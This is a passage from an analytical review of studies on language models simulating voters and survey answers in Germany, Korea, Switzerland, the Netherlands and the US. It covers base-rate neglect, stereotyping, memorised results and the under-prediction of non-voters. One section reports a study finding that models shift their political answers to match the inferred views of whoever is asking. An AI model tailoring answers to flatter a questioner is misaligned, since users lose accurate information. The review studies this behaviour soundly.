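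Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, used personas to test how well language models reproduce German public opinion. They took an open question about the most important problem facing Germany from the GLES panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Each persona listed a person's age, gender, region, two facts about their education and the party they lean towards. The researchers used a classifier to sort the answers into 16 topics, then compared the mix of topics with that of the real respondents.

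The most detailed analysis covered Llama 2, over ten survey waves from 2019 to 2021. Some groups are easier to imitate because their members mostly give the same answer. Once this is taken into account, Llama 2 matched supporters of the Greens and Die Linke better than expected, and AfD supporters worse than expected.

This shows that the model represents some parties' supporters more accurately than others', but not which parties it would over-predict. The researchers gave the model each person's party, so the number of AfD supporters was correct from the start. A model that represents AfD voters poorly might predict too few by missing some of them, or too many by misclassifying other people as AfD voters. GPT-3.5 predicted too few and GPT-4o too many.

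A model's default lean should matter most when the persona says little about the person's politics. Kang's Korean simulation shows this. In one version, two models received only demographic facts about each person, and the people Kang had classed as politically moderate voted for the progressive side in 82% of cases, averaged over five elections. In the full version, which stated each person's orientation and described moderates as equally open to both camps, the share fell to 59%.

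But the lean varied. With the stripped-down prompt, Qwen3 gave the progressive side 98% of the moderates' votes for 2022 and 2% for 2024. The training data were the same both times, so they can't explain the reversal on their own.

Two other studies from 2026 found that a model's lean depends on how it is measured. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, about 500 issues that divide American Democrats and Republicans. By default, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. The share fell to between 14% and 43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose less, to between 85% and 93%, when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

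The researchers think the models respond as if the questioner leans left. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, without being told who that was, the models gave the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. A dozen facts about the voter should be able to override a model's lean if one sentence about the questioner can reverse it.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that the lean also depends on the kind of question. On a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, 66 models agreed most with left-wing parties. When Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums and asked them to vote yes or no, they agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. Language also affected some models' answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages in 98% of cases, compared with 50% for Mistral's model.

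Voting for a party in a past election is more like voting in a referendum than responding to a list of policy statements. A model that scores left-leaning on a questionnaire therefore may not give the Greens or Die Linke too many votes.

### Could the models have known the result?

The training data of all the models in the German studies very probably include the 2017 result. The poor totals that Holtdirk and colleagues cite as evidence against memorisation suggest that the models did not simply repeat this result. But the models could still have learned it, because a model can learn a national total without having a way to apply it to one person at a time.

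Imagine a model that has memorised the AfD's 12.6%. Half of a sample of 100 people want to limit immigration. The model gives each of them a 40% chance of having voted AfD, and everyone else a 5% chance. The predicted total is

$$50\times 0.40+50\times 0.05=22.5$$

or almost twice the figure the model has memorised. It cannot notice the discrepancy, because it sees each person separately and never learns how many others in the sample want to limit immigration. To make the total come out right, it would have to know the make-up of the sample as well as the result.

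GPT-4.1 had learned the Czech result almost exactly but did not reproduce it in the simulation. Asking GPT-4o for the German result without a persona would be an easy way to check whether it has learned that result.

Holtdirk and colleagues blame training data for inaccurate totals, but Neruda and colleagues think it explains why their own totals were accurate. Neruda and colleagues argue that the text contains so much about which kinds of people support which party that the models only had to compress it. They add that individual errors can cancel out, provided they don't all favour the same parties. GPT-4o's errors on Germany did not cancel out, which could happen whether or not the model had learned the result.

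Memorised results can affect a model's answers more directly when the question is about the outcome itself. In Barmettler's test, GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, some of them held five years earlier. The model may have judged the Swiss electorate very well or remembered some of the results.

Models can also draw on text about the wrong year. Ma and colleagues asked Gemma, a small Google model, for Germany's most important problem in November 2019, and 42% of its answers mentioned Covid-19, which was not yet known. In the same way, text about the AfD's later growth could raise its simulated share for 2017. That would help explain GPT-4o's surplus for the AfD, but not its surplus for Die Linke, which lost almost half its vote share at the next election.

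Memorised results could also contribute to the underestimates of non-voters. Published party shares exclude non-voters, so a model that relied on them would predict no abstention. However, this can explain only a small part of the German errors. Giving every respondent the official party shares and a zero chance of abstaining would produce a TVD of about 0.17 against the survey, while the best of the eight models scored 0.30. GPT-4-Turbo also predicted far too few non-voters for the 2024 European election before it took place, so models can make this error without a memorised result.

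## Why do models assign too many people to parties at the extremes?

A model that gives extreme parties too many votes probably treats a few political answers, such as a wish for less immigration, as near-certain predictors of how someone votes. Studies of American opinion show that language models exaggerate the links between people's party and their opinions, sometimes severely. It is less certain that this causes GPT-4o to give Die Linke and the AfD too many votes, because relying too heavily on such answers can also give an extreme party too few.

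### What remains without party identification

In the later German study, Holtdirk and colleagues removed party identification from the prompt, so the zero-shot models had to rely on the person's left-right position, views on immigration and income inequality, and demographics. The models then over-predicted both Die Linke and the AfD.

The paper reports this result in several experiments, but these experiments don't confirm it independently, because they differ only in the training sample, which the zero-shot models never use.

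CatBoost and the Llama models that the researchers fine-tuned on 80% of the survey still came close to the true vote shares without party identification, their best predictor. Their training data showed how many respondents voted for each party, so they could use those proportions when a description fitted several parties. A zero-shot model has to estimate the parties' sizes without such data.

Some CDU/CSU voters stand well to the right and want less immigration. If the prompt names the party such a voter identifies with, the vote is easy to predict. If it doesn't, the description also fits an AfD voter. Which party is more likely depends on how common these views are among each party's voters and on how many voters each party has.

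### An example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines these two pieces of information. Suppose a centre-right party C has 30% of all voters, and 10% of its voters place themselves at the far right of the scale. A far-right party R has 10% of all voters, and 25% of them place themselves there. Write *x* for that position. Leaving all other parties aside, the chance that someone at *x* voted for R is

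$$P(R\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(x\mid R)\,P(R)+P(x\mid C)\,P(C)}=\frac{0.25\times 0.10}{0.25\times 0.10+0.10\times 0.30}\approx 0.45$$

Out of 1,000 voters, 25 supporters of the far-right party and 30 supporters of the centre-right party stand at the far right. The centre-right party has slightly more supporters there because it is three times as large overall.

A model that ignores party size compares only the 25% with the 10%:

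$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.10}\approx 0.71$$

Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect when people make it. It may have caused the German errors, but nobody has shown that it did.

A different mistake can produce much the same prediction for this person. The model might estimate the parties' sizes correctly but stereotype their voters. For example, it might place 60% of the far-right party's voters at the far right, but only 5% of the centre-right party's. The table shows how each mistake affects the far-right party's share among the two parties' voters, and its total.

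| | Share at the far right of the scale | Share everywhere else | Total votes per 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 45% | 22% | 100 |
| Model ignores party size | 71% | 45% | 196 |
| Model stereotypes voters | 80% | 12% | 86 |
| Model does both | 92% | 30% | 153 |

The stereotyping model predicts too few votes for the far-right party, even though it is more confident about people at the far right than the model that ignores party size. It assigns nearly everyone else to the centre-right party, and three quarters of the far-right party's voters are among them. In the extreme case, a model that assigns everybody at the far right, and nobody else, to the far-right party would predict 55 votes instead of 100.

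A model that treats a cue as certain therefore inflates a party's share only if more people fit the cue than vote for the party. Views on immigration meet this condition in Germany, where about half the GLES respondents wanted to limit immigration and only about 8% voted AfD. Whether the two ends of the left-right scale meet it depends on how many respondents place themselves there.

### Does GPT-4o ignore party size?

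Ignoring party size can't be GPT-4o's only mistake, because that alone should also have raised the predicted shares of small parties near the centre. GPT-4o instead gave the FDP 3.3% of the vote, compared with 10.1% in the survey, where the FDP had more voters than either Die Linke or the AfD. GPT-4o must also have linked certain views more closely to Die Linke and the AfD than to the FDP, or something else must have made it predict the FDP less often.

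The simplest test would be to state each party's size in the prompt. If the surpluses shrank, the model had not been using that information properly before. But the test wouldn't show whether the model also relies on stereotypes.

To separate the two mistakes, researchers could ask the model how large each party is and what share of its voters hold a given position. They could then apply Bayes' rule to those figures and compare the result with the model's prediction for a persona in that position. If the figures are accurate but the prediction is too high, the model is neglecting party size. If the model greatly overstates how many AfD voters are on the far right, it is stereotyping them.

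Another option is to keep the persona and change the election. The AfD won no seats in 2013 and had become a large party by 2025. A model that accounts for party size should give the same person a much lower chance of voting AfD in 2013 than in 2025.

### How tightly do models tie opinions to party?

The best measurements of stereotyping come from American surveys. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party identification and ideology. They then asked the models about topics such as climate policy, taxes and veterans' care, and compared the answers with those of the real respondents. The table shows the results for the one survey on which they tested all three models. A value of 1 means the simulated respondents match the real ones.

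| Simulated value divided by human value | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party identification explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Across all three surveys, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in humans' answers. Chance can't account for this, since the share explained differed by a factor of at most 1.2 between two separate samples of real people.

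The last row is so high because the two errors above it reinforce each other. Take an invented question with a seven-point scale, put to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. If the two parties' averages are a distance *g* apart and the standard deviation within each party is *s*, the share of variation that party explains is

$$R^2=\frac{(g/2)^2}{(g/2)^2+s^2}$$

If two parties' average answers are one point apart and the standard deviation within each party is 1.5, party explains 10% of the variation in answers. If the gap widens to 2.2 points and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.6, roughly the changes that GPT-6.1-Sol made, party explains 77% and becomes a strong predictor of a person's answer.

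GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models on every measure, but the comparison isn't quite fair. It answered all 14 questions in a single reply, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other, while the other two models answered each question separately. Bang and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-Sol on only one survey. Still, these results give no sign that the problem has gone away in newer and stronger models.

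The researchers explain the pattern with Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold views that consistently line up with an ideology. Bang and colleagues write that the simulated public instead "behaves like a population of ideologues". A real German voter may want less immigration and still vote SPD out of habit or because of its pension policy. A model that predicts votes as if everyone's views lined up is likely to misclassify such voters.

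Their framing test shows more directly how models overreact to a single piece of information. In the original experiment, some people saw a news item on crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before rating federal spending. The news item moved their answers on the related topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The same items moved the answers of Qwen's personas by 0.64 standard deviations and those of Gemma's by 0.45.

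Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found similar rigidity in a much larger set of 28 models. They compared the models' synthetic respondents with real ones from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitudes. The single dimension that best summarises the attitudes accounted for more of the variation among synthetic respondents than among real ones. Controlling for the demographic traits in the personas weakened the links between attitudes far more for the models than for humans, which suggests that the models infer many attitudes from those few traits.

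The models also lacked the secondary dimensions found in real opinion. If they represent German politics the same way, that could explain the FDP's losses. The party is to the right on economic policy but fairly liberal on social questions, so a model that places parties only on a single left-right line may rarely choose it over its neighbours. No study has checked this with German data.

### Why American totals can still look right

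In the working draft *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) studied which traits models use. They gave about 30 models the profiles of respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 17,000 Americans, and asked 30 policy questions. They then used regressions to compare how strongly each trait predicted the real and simulated answers. The models relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that they used the other traits accurately.

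The draft also reports that models do much worse on rare groups such as Black Republicans, as one would expect from stereotyping, but its figures for GPT-3.5 don't support that example. GPT-3.5's estimates of support for a policy were off by an average of 27 percentage points among Black Republicans, 30 among all Republicans and 18 among Democrats, so it was bad at simulating Republicans in general and no worse at simulating Black Republicans.

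The average error for the whole sample was 10 points, smaller than for Democrats, Republicans or independents separately, so the groups' errors must have partly cancelled out. In a close two-party race, this means a model can exaggerate partisanship without changing the predicted totals. For example, if 50 people each have a 70% chance of voting Democratic and another 50 each have a 70% chance of voting Republican, a model that raises both figures to 95% still predicts a tie.

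With more than two parties, the errors may not cancel out. If 20 people on the right each have a 30% chance of voting for a far-right party, it should get 6 votes from them. A model that raises the chance to 70% gives it 14. The extra 8 votes come from other parties, and an equal mistake on the left would take still more votes from the centre. GPT-3 could therefore predict accurate shares for American presidential elections while stereotyping voters enough to make a German forecast badly wrong.

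Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal (*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith 2026). Republicans and Black adults were among the groups with especially large errors. Near-universal answers can distort vote shares because a party with a slight lead among people of a certain type can end up with nearly all of them.

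Models don't exaggerate every difference, though. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others. Using the survey's average for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers. But the study grouped people by traits such as sex, age, education and income. The evidence for consistent exaggeration mainly concerns party identification and ideology, which models apparently treat as more informative than they are.

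### What happens when voters ask for advice

Voting advice is a different task, since the model has to say whom a person *should* vote for, but it isolates how a model gets from a person's opinions to a party. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 GLES respondents who had voted in the 2025 German election. The model received their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change, and how important each issue was to them, but not their party identification, place on the left-right scale or demographics.

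Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of them, although just under 15% had voted for it. It recommended Die Linke to under 2%.

Atkinson and Saproza also calculated which party each voter was closest to, using experts' ratings of the parties' positions. If $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue *i*, $z_{ij}$ the position of party *j*, and $w_i$ the importance the voter gives the issue, the distance to the party is

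$$D_j=\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-z_{ij}|$$

and the best match is the party with the smallest distance. This rule pays no attention to party size, and for advice that is correct, since a party's popularity has no bearing on how well it matches a voter's views.

The rule matched 19% of the voters with the AfD and 5% with Die Linke. About 4 percentage points of Gemini's AfD surplus therefore come from considering only the three issues and ignoring habit, candidates and the stigma of voting for the far right. The other 10 points are due to Gemini. AfD voters who hid their choice from the interviewers could account for some of the 4 points, but not the other 10.

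Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the expert ratings matched with CDU/CSU or the FDP. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may see CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. To see how much such a mistake can matter, we can imagine a voter who is at 9 on immigration and at 6 on each of the other two issues, on scales from 1 to 11. The voter gives immigration an importance of 5 and each of the other issues an importance of 3.

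| | Immigration | Taxes and services | Climate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-right party | 8 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Far-right party | 11 | 4 | 10 | 28 |
| Centre-right party, misplaced on immigration | 5 | 4 | 7 | 29 |

Misplacing the centre-right party by three points on a single issue more than doubles its distance from the voter and makes the far-right party the better match. A model that makes the same mistake when predicting votes could overstate the AfD's share.

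They also suggest that Gemini may favour the party that pushes hardest in the voter's preferred direction, even if it goes further than the voter wants. That should benefit parties at both extremes, but Gemini recommended the SPD to most of the voters whom the expert ratings matched with Die Linke.

GPT-4o gave Die Linke more than twice its true share for 2017. The party's name may contribute to the error, because "Die Linke" means "The Left" and nearly matches the description of a persona that places itself on the left. GPT-3.5, which also over-predicted the party, sometimes answered only with "a left party". Gemini's prompt left out where people placed themselves on the left-right scale, which would explain why it didn't make this error. Researchers could test the idea by removing the scale from the prompt or giving the party a neutral name.

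### Chatbots and the Dutch election

The Dutch data protection authority ran a similar test before the parliamentary election of October 2025, comparing four chatbots with two established online voting aids (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025, *AP warns*). Either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one of the chatbots. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25%, and reports that the chatbots steered most right-wing preferences to the PVV and most left-wing preferences to GroenLinks-PvdA.

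This looks like the German pattern, but extremity alone doesn't explain the chatbots' choices. GroenLinks-PvdA is not the furthest left of the Dutch parties, yet the chatbots put it first much more often than the Socialist Party. Party size also mattered. The PVV was leading in the polls, according to Firstpost, while four smaller parties almost never came first, even when the answers matched their positions exactly. A model that used only the positions would have recommended those parties in such cases.

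The chatbots seem instead to have picked one prominent party on each side. If so, they gave too much weight to a party's prominence, whereas the Bayes example assumes that a model gives too little weight to a party's size. Gemini's recommendations in Germany only partly fit this pattern. They overrepresented the AfD and underrepresented Die Linke, but CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens all came close to their actual shares.

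### GPT-3.5 and the missing AfD voters

GPT-3.5 is a counterexample, since it under-predicted the AfD's share for 2017. Over-reliance on cues can explain this if the cue was party identification, because only half as many respondents identified with the AfD as voted for it. Relying too heavily on a wish for less immigration would have led the model to over-predict the AfD's share.

That doesn't cover all the cases. GPT-4-Turbo and most of the zero-shot models in the later study also under-predicted the German far right, and GPT-4-Turbo was never given anyone's party identification. GPT-3.5 relied too little on views about immigration, which it didn't link with voting for the AfD.

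An explanation that allows for errors in either direction needs a separate measure of how strongly each model relies on each cue, like the regressions von der Heyde and colleagues ran for GPT-3.5. A similar analysis of GPT-4o, with and without party identification in the prompt, would show whether left-right position and views on immigration affect its predictions more than they affect real votes. If they don't, something else must explain why GPT-4o assigns too many people to Die Linke and the AfD.

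## Why is not voting harder to predict than party choice?

Persona prompts describe people's political views, which suggest which party they chose but give little indication of whether they voted. This helps explain why models struggle to identify individual non-voters. It doesn't explain why most models predict too few non-voters overall, because a model can get the total right without knowing who abstained. More likely causes are questions that assume the person voted and models that are too certain about each person.

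### What predicts turnout?

Electoral research finds that people who follow politics, have more schooling or voted last time are more likely to vote, and that young adults are less likely to vote than middle-aged people. Many people also see voting as a duty and do it even when the result isn't in doubt. Campaigns can also affect turnout. In randomised experiments in the United States, home visits from canvassers made people more likely to vote.

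In 1968, the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook expressed the decision to vote as a formula:

$$R = pB - C + D$$

B is how much a person gains if their preferred party wins, and p is the chance that their vote decides the election. C is the burden of voting, such as the time it takes, and D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty. The person votes if R is above zero.

Suppose a win for someone's preferred party is worth 10,000 euros to them, and their chance of deciding the election is one in ten million. Then pB is a tenth of a cent, so whether they vote depends almost entirely on C and D. Their choice of party depends on B, because they prefer the party whose victory would benefit them most. A persona prompt that gives someone's left-right position and views on immigration contains a lot of information about B and almost none about C or D.

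### What do the prompts contain?

The table shows which turnout predictors each of the four sets of personas included. The last column covers the American personas that Morris, Leff and Enns built for Verasight in 2026.

| | Germany 2017 | EU 2024 | Czech Republic 2021 | US 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and education | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interest in politics | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether the person voted last time | No | No | No | Yes |
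| Sense of duty | No | No | No | No |
| Contact by a campaign | No | No | No | No |

The German prompts contain some information relevant to turnout. Besides age and education, they give the person's income and how strongly they identify with a party, and people with strong party ties are more likely to vote. But the prompts leave out interest in politics. Neruda and colleagues included it in the Czech personas because earlier research had found that it strongly affects who votes. One persona is a 43-year-old man in a village near Prague who is "rather not interested in politics".

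All ten facts in the Czech personas affected the models' predictions to a statistically significant degree, and education and age had the largest effects. The analysis doesn't separate turnout from party choice, so we can't tell whether a lack of interest in politics made the models more likely to predict abstention. Neruda and colleagues suggest testing this by giving a model two personas that differ only in their interest in politics.

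In the European election study, von der Heyde and three co-authors included interest in politics in every full persona, but GPT-4-Turbo still overestimated average turnout by 34 percentage points.

Past voting should be a stronger clue. Morris and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 personas that could include the statement "I did not vote in the 2024 election", and asked how likely each person was to vote in 2026. The predicted shares were off by an average of 4.3 percentage points over five answers, from "would definitely vote" to "don't know". For the question of which party's candidate the person would support, the average error was 1.8 points over three answers. The TVD is half the sum of the errors:

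$$\text{turnout: }\frac{5\times 4.3}{2}\approx 10.8\text{ points}\qquad\text{party: }\frac{3\times 1.8}{2}=2.7\text{ points}$$

The model's error was about four times as large for turnout as for party choice (0.11 compared with 0.03), even though the model had each persona's voting record. Part of the difference may come from the answer scale, since it is hard to predict whether someone will say "definitely" or "probably". The researchers also had to estimate the voting records statistically, because they built the personas from census data, which don't include voting history. And the survey measured intentions, which don't reliably predict who actually votes.

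Morris and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which Verasight gave a model the voting histories of survey respondents, taken from official records. Verasight also included an opinion on tariffs, used step-by-step reasoning and tried a newer model. Predictions improved on some questions and got worse on others. The summary covers only opinions and party preference, so it doesn't show whether the histories would have helped to identify non-voters.

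### Does the question assume a vote?

In election surveys, interviewers normally ask first whether someone voted, then ask only the voters which party they chose. Holtdirk and colleagues combined the two steps by asking "Which party did you vote for in the federal election?", so a non-voter has to reject the question's premise that they voted to answer correctly.

Combining the steps also lowers the share of non-voters predicted by a model that ignores the persona. If the model spreads its probability evenly over eight answers, it predicts 12.5% non-voters, compared with 50% if it first splits its probability evenly between "voted" and "did not vote". Real models do use the persona, but combining the steps may still lower the share of non-voters they predict.

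The results so far fit this idea. When turnout was a separate question or part of a two-part question, models predicted non-voter shares of 16.5% (GPT-3.5 in Germany), 17% (GPT-4-Turbo in the EU) and at least 61% (GPT-4.1-nano in the Czech Republic). When the question covered only the choice of party or candidate, GPT-4o predicted 1.9% in Germany, and Qwen3 predicted about 1% in South Korea's presidential elections. Qwen2.5-3B is an exception, with 25.5% in Germany. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models, countries and personas also differ.

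The wording can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4-Turbo's prompt asked whether the person would vote, and its 17% was only a third of the real figure.

The Czech study suggests that the answer form may matter more than the sentence before it. Although its personas ended with "I voted for:", GPT-4.1-nano predicted mass abstention on a form with a separate field for turnout. When GPT-4.1-nano or GPT-4o-mini predicted that a persona would not vote, it nearly always left the party preference empty too, so the two answers were consistent.

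No study has asked the same model different versions of the vote question and compared the predicted shares of non-voters. A simple experiment would use the same German personas with three versions: (1) which party the person voted for; (2) whether they voted and, if so, for which party; and (3) whether they voted, with party asked separately. If the predicted share of non-voters rose sharply from the first version to the third, the wording would account for much of the error.

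### Do disengaged people leave less text to learn from?

Language models learn from text, and people who don't care about politics presumably write little about it. Von der Heyde and colleagues cite research showing that people who post about politics online tend to be more interested in it and more polarised than others. They also note that GPT-3's training data relied heavily on a few sources, including Wikipedia and Reddit, whose contributors are fairly similar. Such text may contain many explanations of why people vote for the Greens but few of why people don't vote.

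The main evidence that models fit engaged people better comes from BERT, an early Google language model that predates today's chatbots and fills in missing words. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained each copy of BERT on a week of Covid-19 coverage from one outlet: CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. They then rewrote survey questions as sentences with a missing word, such as "necessary" or "unnecessary" in a sentence about closing most businesses. They compared the probabilities each copy gave to the possible words with the answers of people who named that outlet as their main news source.

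The correlation between the news-trained models' scores and the survey answers was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without that training. The scores predicted answers better for groups in which more people followed the coverage "very closely". Adding attention and demographics to the regression raised the share of variation it explained from 27% to 33%.

This result supports only part of the argument. Chu and colleagues measured how closely people followed the news, and those who follow it closely may take their opinions from it. That is a different explanation from disengaged people leaving less text behind. The comparison also included only people with a main news source, which excludes those least interested in the news, and none of the questions were about turnout.

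Later results are mixed. In the 2026 Senate races, GPT-6-sol did especially badly on people who had not voted in 2024, which fits the argument. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo simulated votes less accurately for younger age groups. Young people vote less, but they are active on the internet, so a lack of text by them probably isn't the reason. They may be harder to predict because they have weaker ties to a party.

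Models can also learn about non-voters from text that other people wrote. Researchers publish studies of who abstains, and newspapers report turnout after every election. A model can learn from such reports that about a quarter of Germans didn't vote in 2017.

GPT-3.5 is the strongest counterexample because it predicted too many non-voters, even though its training text presumably had the same shortage of disengaged authors. This shortage could make a model's predictions about non-voters less accurate, but it doesn't determine whether they are too high or too low.

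### Missing "don't know" answers

Models also avoid another noncommittal answer, "don't know". Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, gave OpenAI models the personas of 1,500 American adults from a Verasight survey and included "don't know/not sure" among the possible answers. When asked whether they approved of Donald Trump's work as president, 3% of the real respondents chose this answer, but the models almost never did.

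The gap was much larger on a less familiar question, about limiting cities' power to restrict the building of dense housing:

| | Real respondents | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The proposal to limit the rules, the least popular answer in the survey, gained 31 percentage points, slightly more than the 29 that "don't know" lost. Leaving out one answer can thus distort the shares of the others. If a model leaves out non-voters in the same way, the extra votes may go to parties that are not popular among real voters.

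Part of the gap comes from the instructions. Morris told the models to return the answer they thought most likely for each persona. If every persona has a 3% chance of not knowing, a model that follows this instruction correctly will never answer "don't know". This could fully explain the Trump result. It explains the zoning question less well, because "don't know" should have been the most likely answer for at least some personas.

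Morris and colleagues later tried to correct for this in the 2026 test. They told GPT-5.4 to expect 2% to 5% "don't know" answers on familiar questions and 18% to 35% on obscure ones, with more among people who are younger, have less education or follow the news less. They don't report the resulting shares of "don't know" separately, so it's unclear how well the instruction worked. They also suggest a separate step to predict whether a person has an opinion, much like the turnout probability in the Czech study.

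Non-voters and people who answer "don't know" are both more likely to be young, less educated and uninterested in politics. Neither "did not vote" nor "don't know" is a substantive choice, so a model that has learned to give helpful, definite replies might avoid both answers.

Answering "don't know" and reporting not having voted mean different things. "Don't know" means that someone has not formed an opinion or doesn't want to share it. A non-voter may have firm opinions and a favourite party, but have stayed at home because of illness, a long shift or the belief that one vote makes no difference. A model could correctly infer that such a person prefers the AfD and then wrongly predict an AfD vote. Being very good at recognising people who have no opinion would not prevent this mistake. If a model misses "don't know" answers, it is therefore less surprising that it also misses non-voters,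 but the two errors may have different causes.

### Do models avoid every uncommon answer?

In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) compared GPT-5.2's answers with those of 2,000 American adults on 52 questions that allowed one answer each. The model tended to over-predict answers that few people chose and under-predict common ones. When the real share of an answer rose by 10 percentage points, the predicted share rose by 8.2 points on average. This is evidence against the idea that models predict few non-voters simply because they neglect any answer that only a minority gives.

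The questions had 305 answer options in total, or about six each, so the average share was 17%. A regression line passes through the average, which gives the typical prediction for an answer with the same share as non-voters in the later German study:

$$17.0+0.82\times(14.5-17.0)\approx 15.0\%$$

The predicted share for an answer that 14.5% of people give should thus be about right on average. Individual predictions were scattered widely around that line, with a mean error of 14.5 points. Very rare answers are also more likely to be over-predicted because a share can't fall below zero. Still, a general tendency of this kind would not produce GPT-4o's figure of 1.9% non-voters.

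On questions that allowed several answers, GPT-5.2 never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of respondents had picked. So a model can miss a common answer completely, but whether it does depends on the type of question.

Morris and Leff also found that average errors were smallest on opinions that divide the parties, such as restricting Black Lives Matter protests (2.5 points) or responsibility for the war in Ukraine (5.3 points). Errors were among the largest on personal experiences, such as having received inadequate medical care (30 points). They explain that such experiences vary a great deal among people with the same demographic traits. This pattern fits the difference between party choice and turnout, since whether someone voted depends partly on the same kind of personal circumstances. However, turnout is more closely related to age and education than many experiences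 are.

### Abstention in simulated referendums

Barmettler reports that models asked to vote in 48 Swiss referendums "rarely abstain", even on the ten for which at least one major party made no recommendation. This looks like further evidence that models avoid abstention, especially since about half of eligible Swiss voters typically don't vote in a referendum.

This is weak evidence, however, because the prompt told the models to answer only yes or no. A model could abstain only by breaking that instruction, and Barmettler counted such replies as refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no usable vote in 98% of cases when it received the short German summaries, but in only 13% when it received the full booklets. Barmettler left it out of the main analysis, so the finding that models rarely abstain is based on models that usually followed the instruction.

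The models also voted without being given any persona, such as an uninterested or busy citizen, so the test couldn't show whether they recognise such people.

### How much can missing information explain?

Missing information makes it harder to tell who abstained, but it needn't change the predicted total. Suppose a model gives each persona the true share of non-voters among people who fit that description. If $x_j$ stands for the facts about person *j*, the average over all N people is

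$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}P(\text{non-voter}\mid x_j)=P(\text{non-voter})$$

This holds no matter how much information each description contains. If the descriptions contained no facts, the model should give everyone in the German survey a 14.5% chance of having abstained, and the total would be exactly right.

Holtdirk and colleagues trained classifiers on most of the survey, using the same facts as the prompts, and these classifiers came close to the survey's share of non-voters. This shows that the prompts contained enough information for an accurate total, but not that the facts predict turnout well. One of the study's baselines, a classifier that ignores the facts and draws answers at random in proportion to those in its training data, would also get the total about right.

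Their other experiments show that the classifiers' totals come from the training answers. When they trained CatBoost only on students or only on unemployed people, two groups with a higher share of non-voters than the whole survey, it predicted too many non-voters for everyone else, even though the facts about each person were the same as before.

The facts seem to be weak predictors of who abstains. Even the regression in the GPT-3.5 study reached an F1 score of only 0.35 for non-voters, compared with 0.50 or more for each of the six main parties. More information about interest, habit and duty would probably raise that score.

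When predictors are weak, a model that is too certain about each person can get the total wrong. In an invented survey of 100 people, 15 did not vote. These were 7 of the 20 people who identify with no party and 8 of the 80 who identify with one.

| How the model predicts | Total non-voters |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone a 15% chance of abstaining | 15 |
| Gives people without a party a 35% chance and the others 10% | 15 |
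| Is certain of the likelier outcome for each person | 0 |
| Is certain that everyone without a party abstained | 20 |

The first two models get the total number of non-voters right, although neither can identify any individual non-voter with certainty. The third has the same information as the second but treats a 65% or 90% chance of voting as a certainty, so it predicts no non-voters. Averaging its probabilities doesn't help, because it gives everyone a 0% chance of not voting. The fourth is just as overconfident but predicts too many non-voters, and 13 of the 20 it predicts actually voted.

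GPT-4o predicts almost no non-voters, which resembles the third model, and GPT-3.5 predicts too many, which resembles the fourth. The two GPT models had almost the same facts about almost the same people, at least when GPT-4o's prompt included party identification. Missing information therefore can't explain why one total is too low and the other too high.

The probabilities that Holtdirk and colleagues recorded for each respondent could show whether overconfidence explains GPT-4o's total. If GPT-4o usually put almost all its probability on one party, even for people who identify with no party, it was overconfident. If it spread its probability over several parties but still gave "non-voter" almost none, the more likely cause would be a question that assumes the respondent votes.

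## What brings predicted shares closer to the survey?

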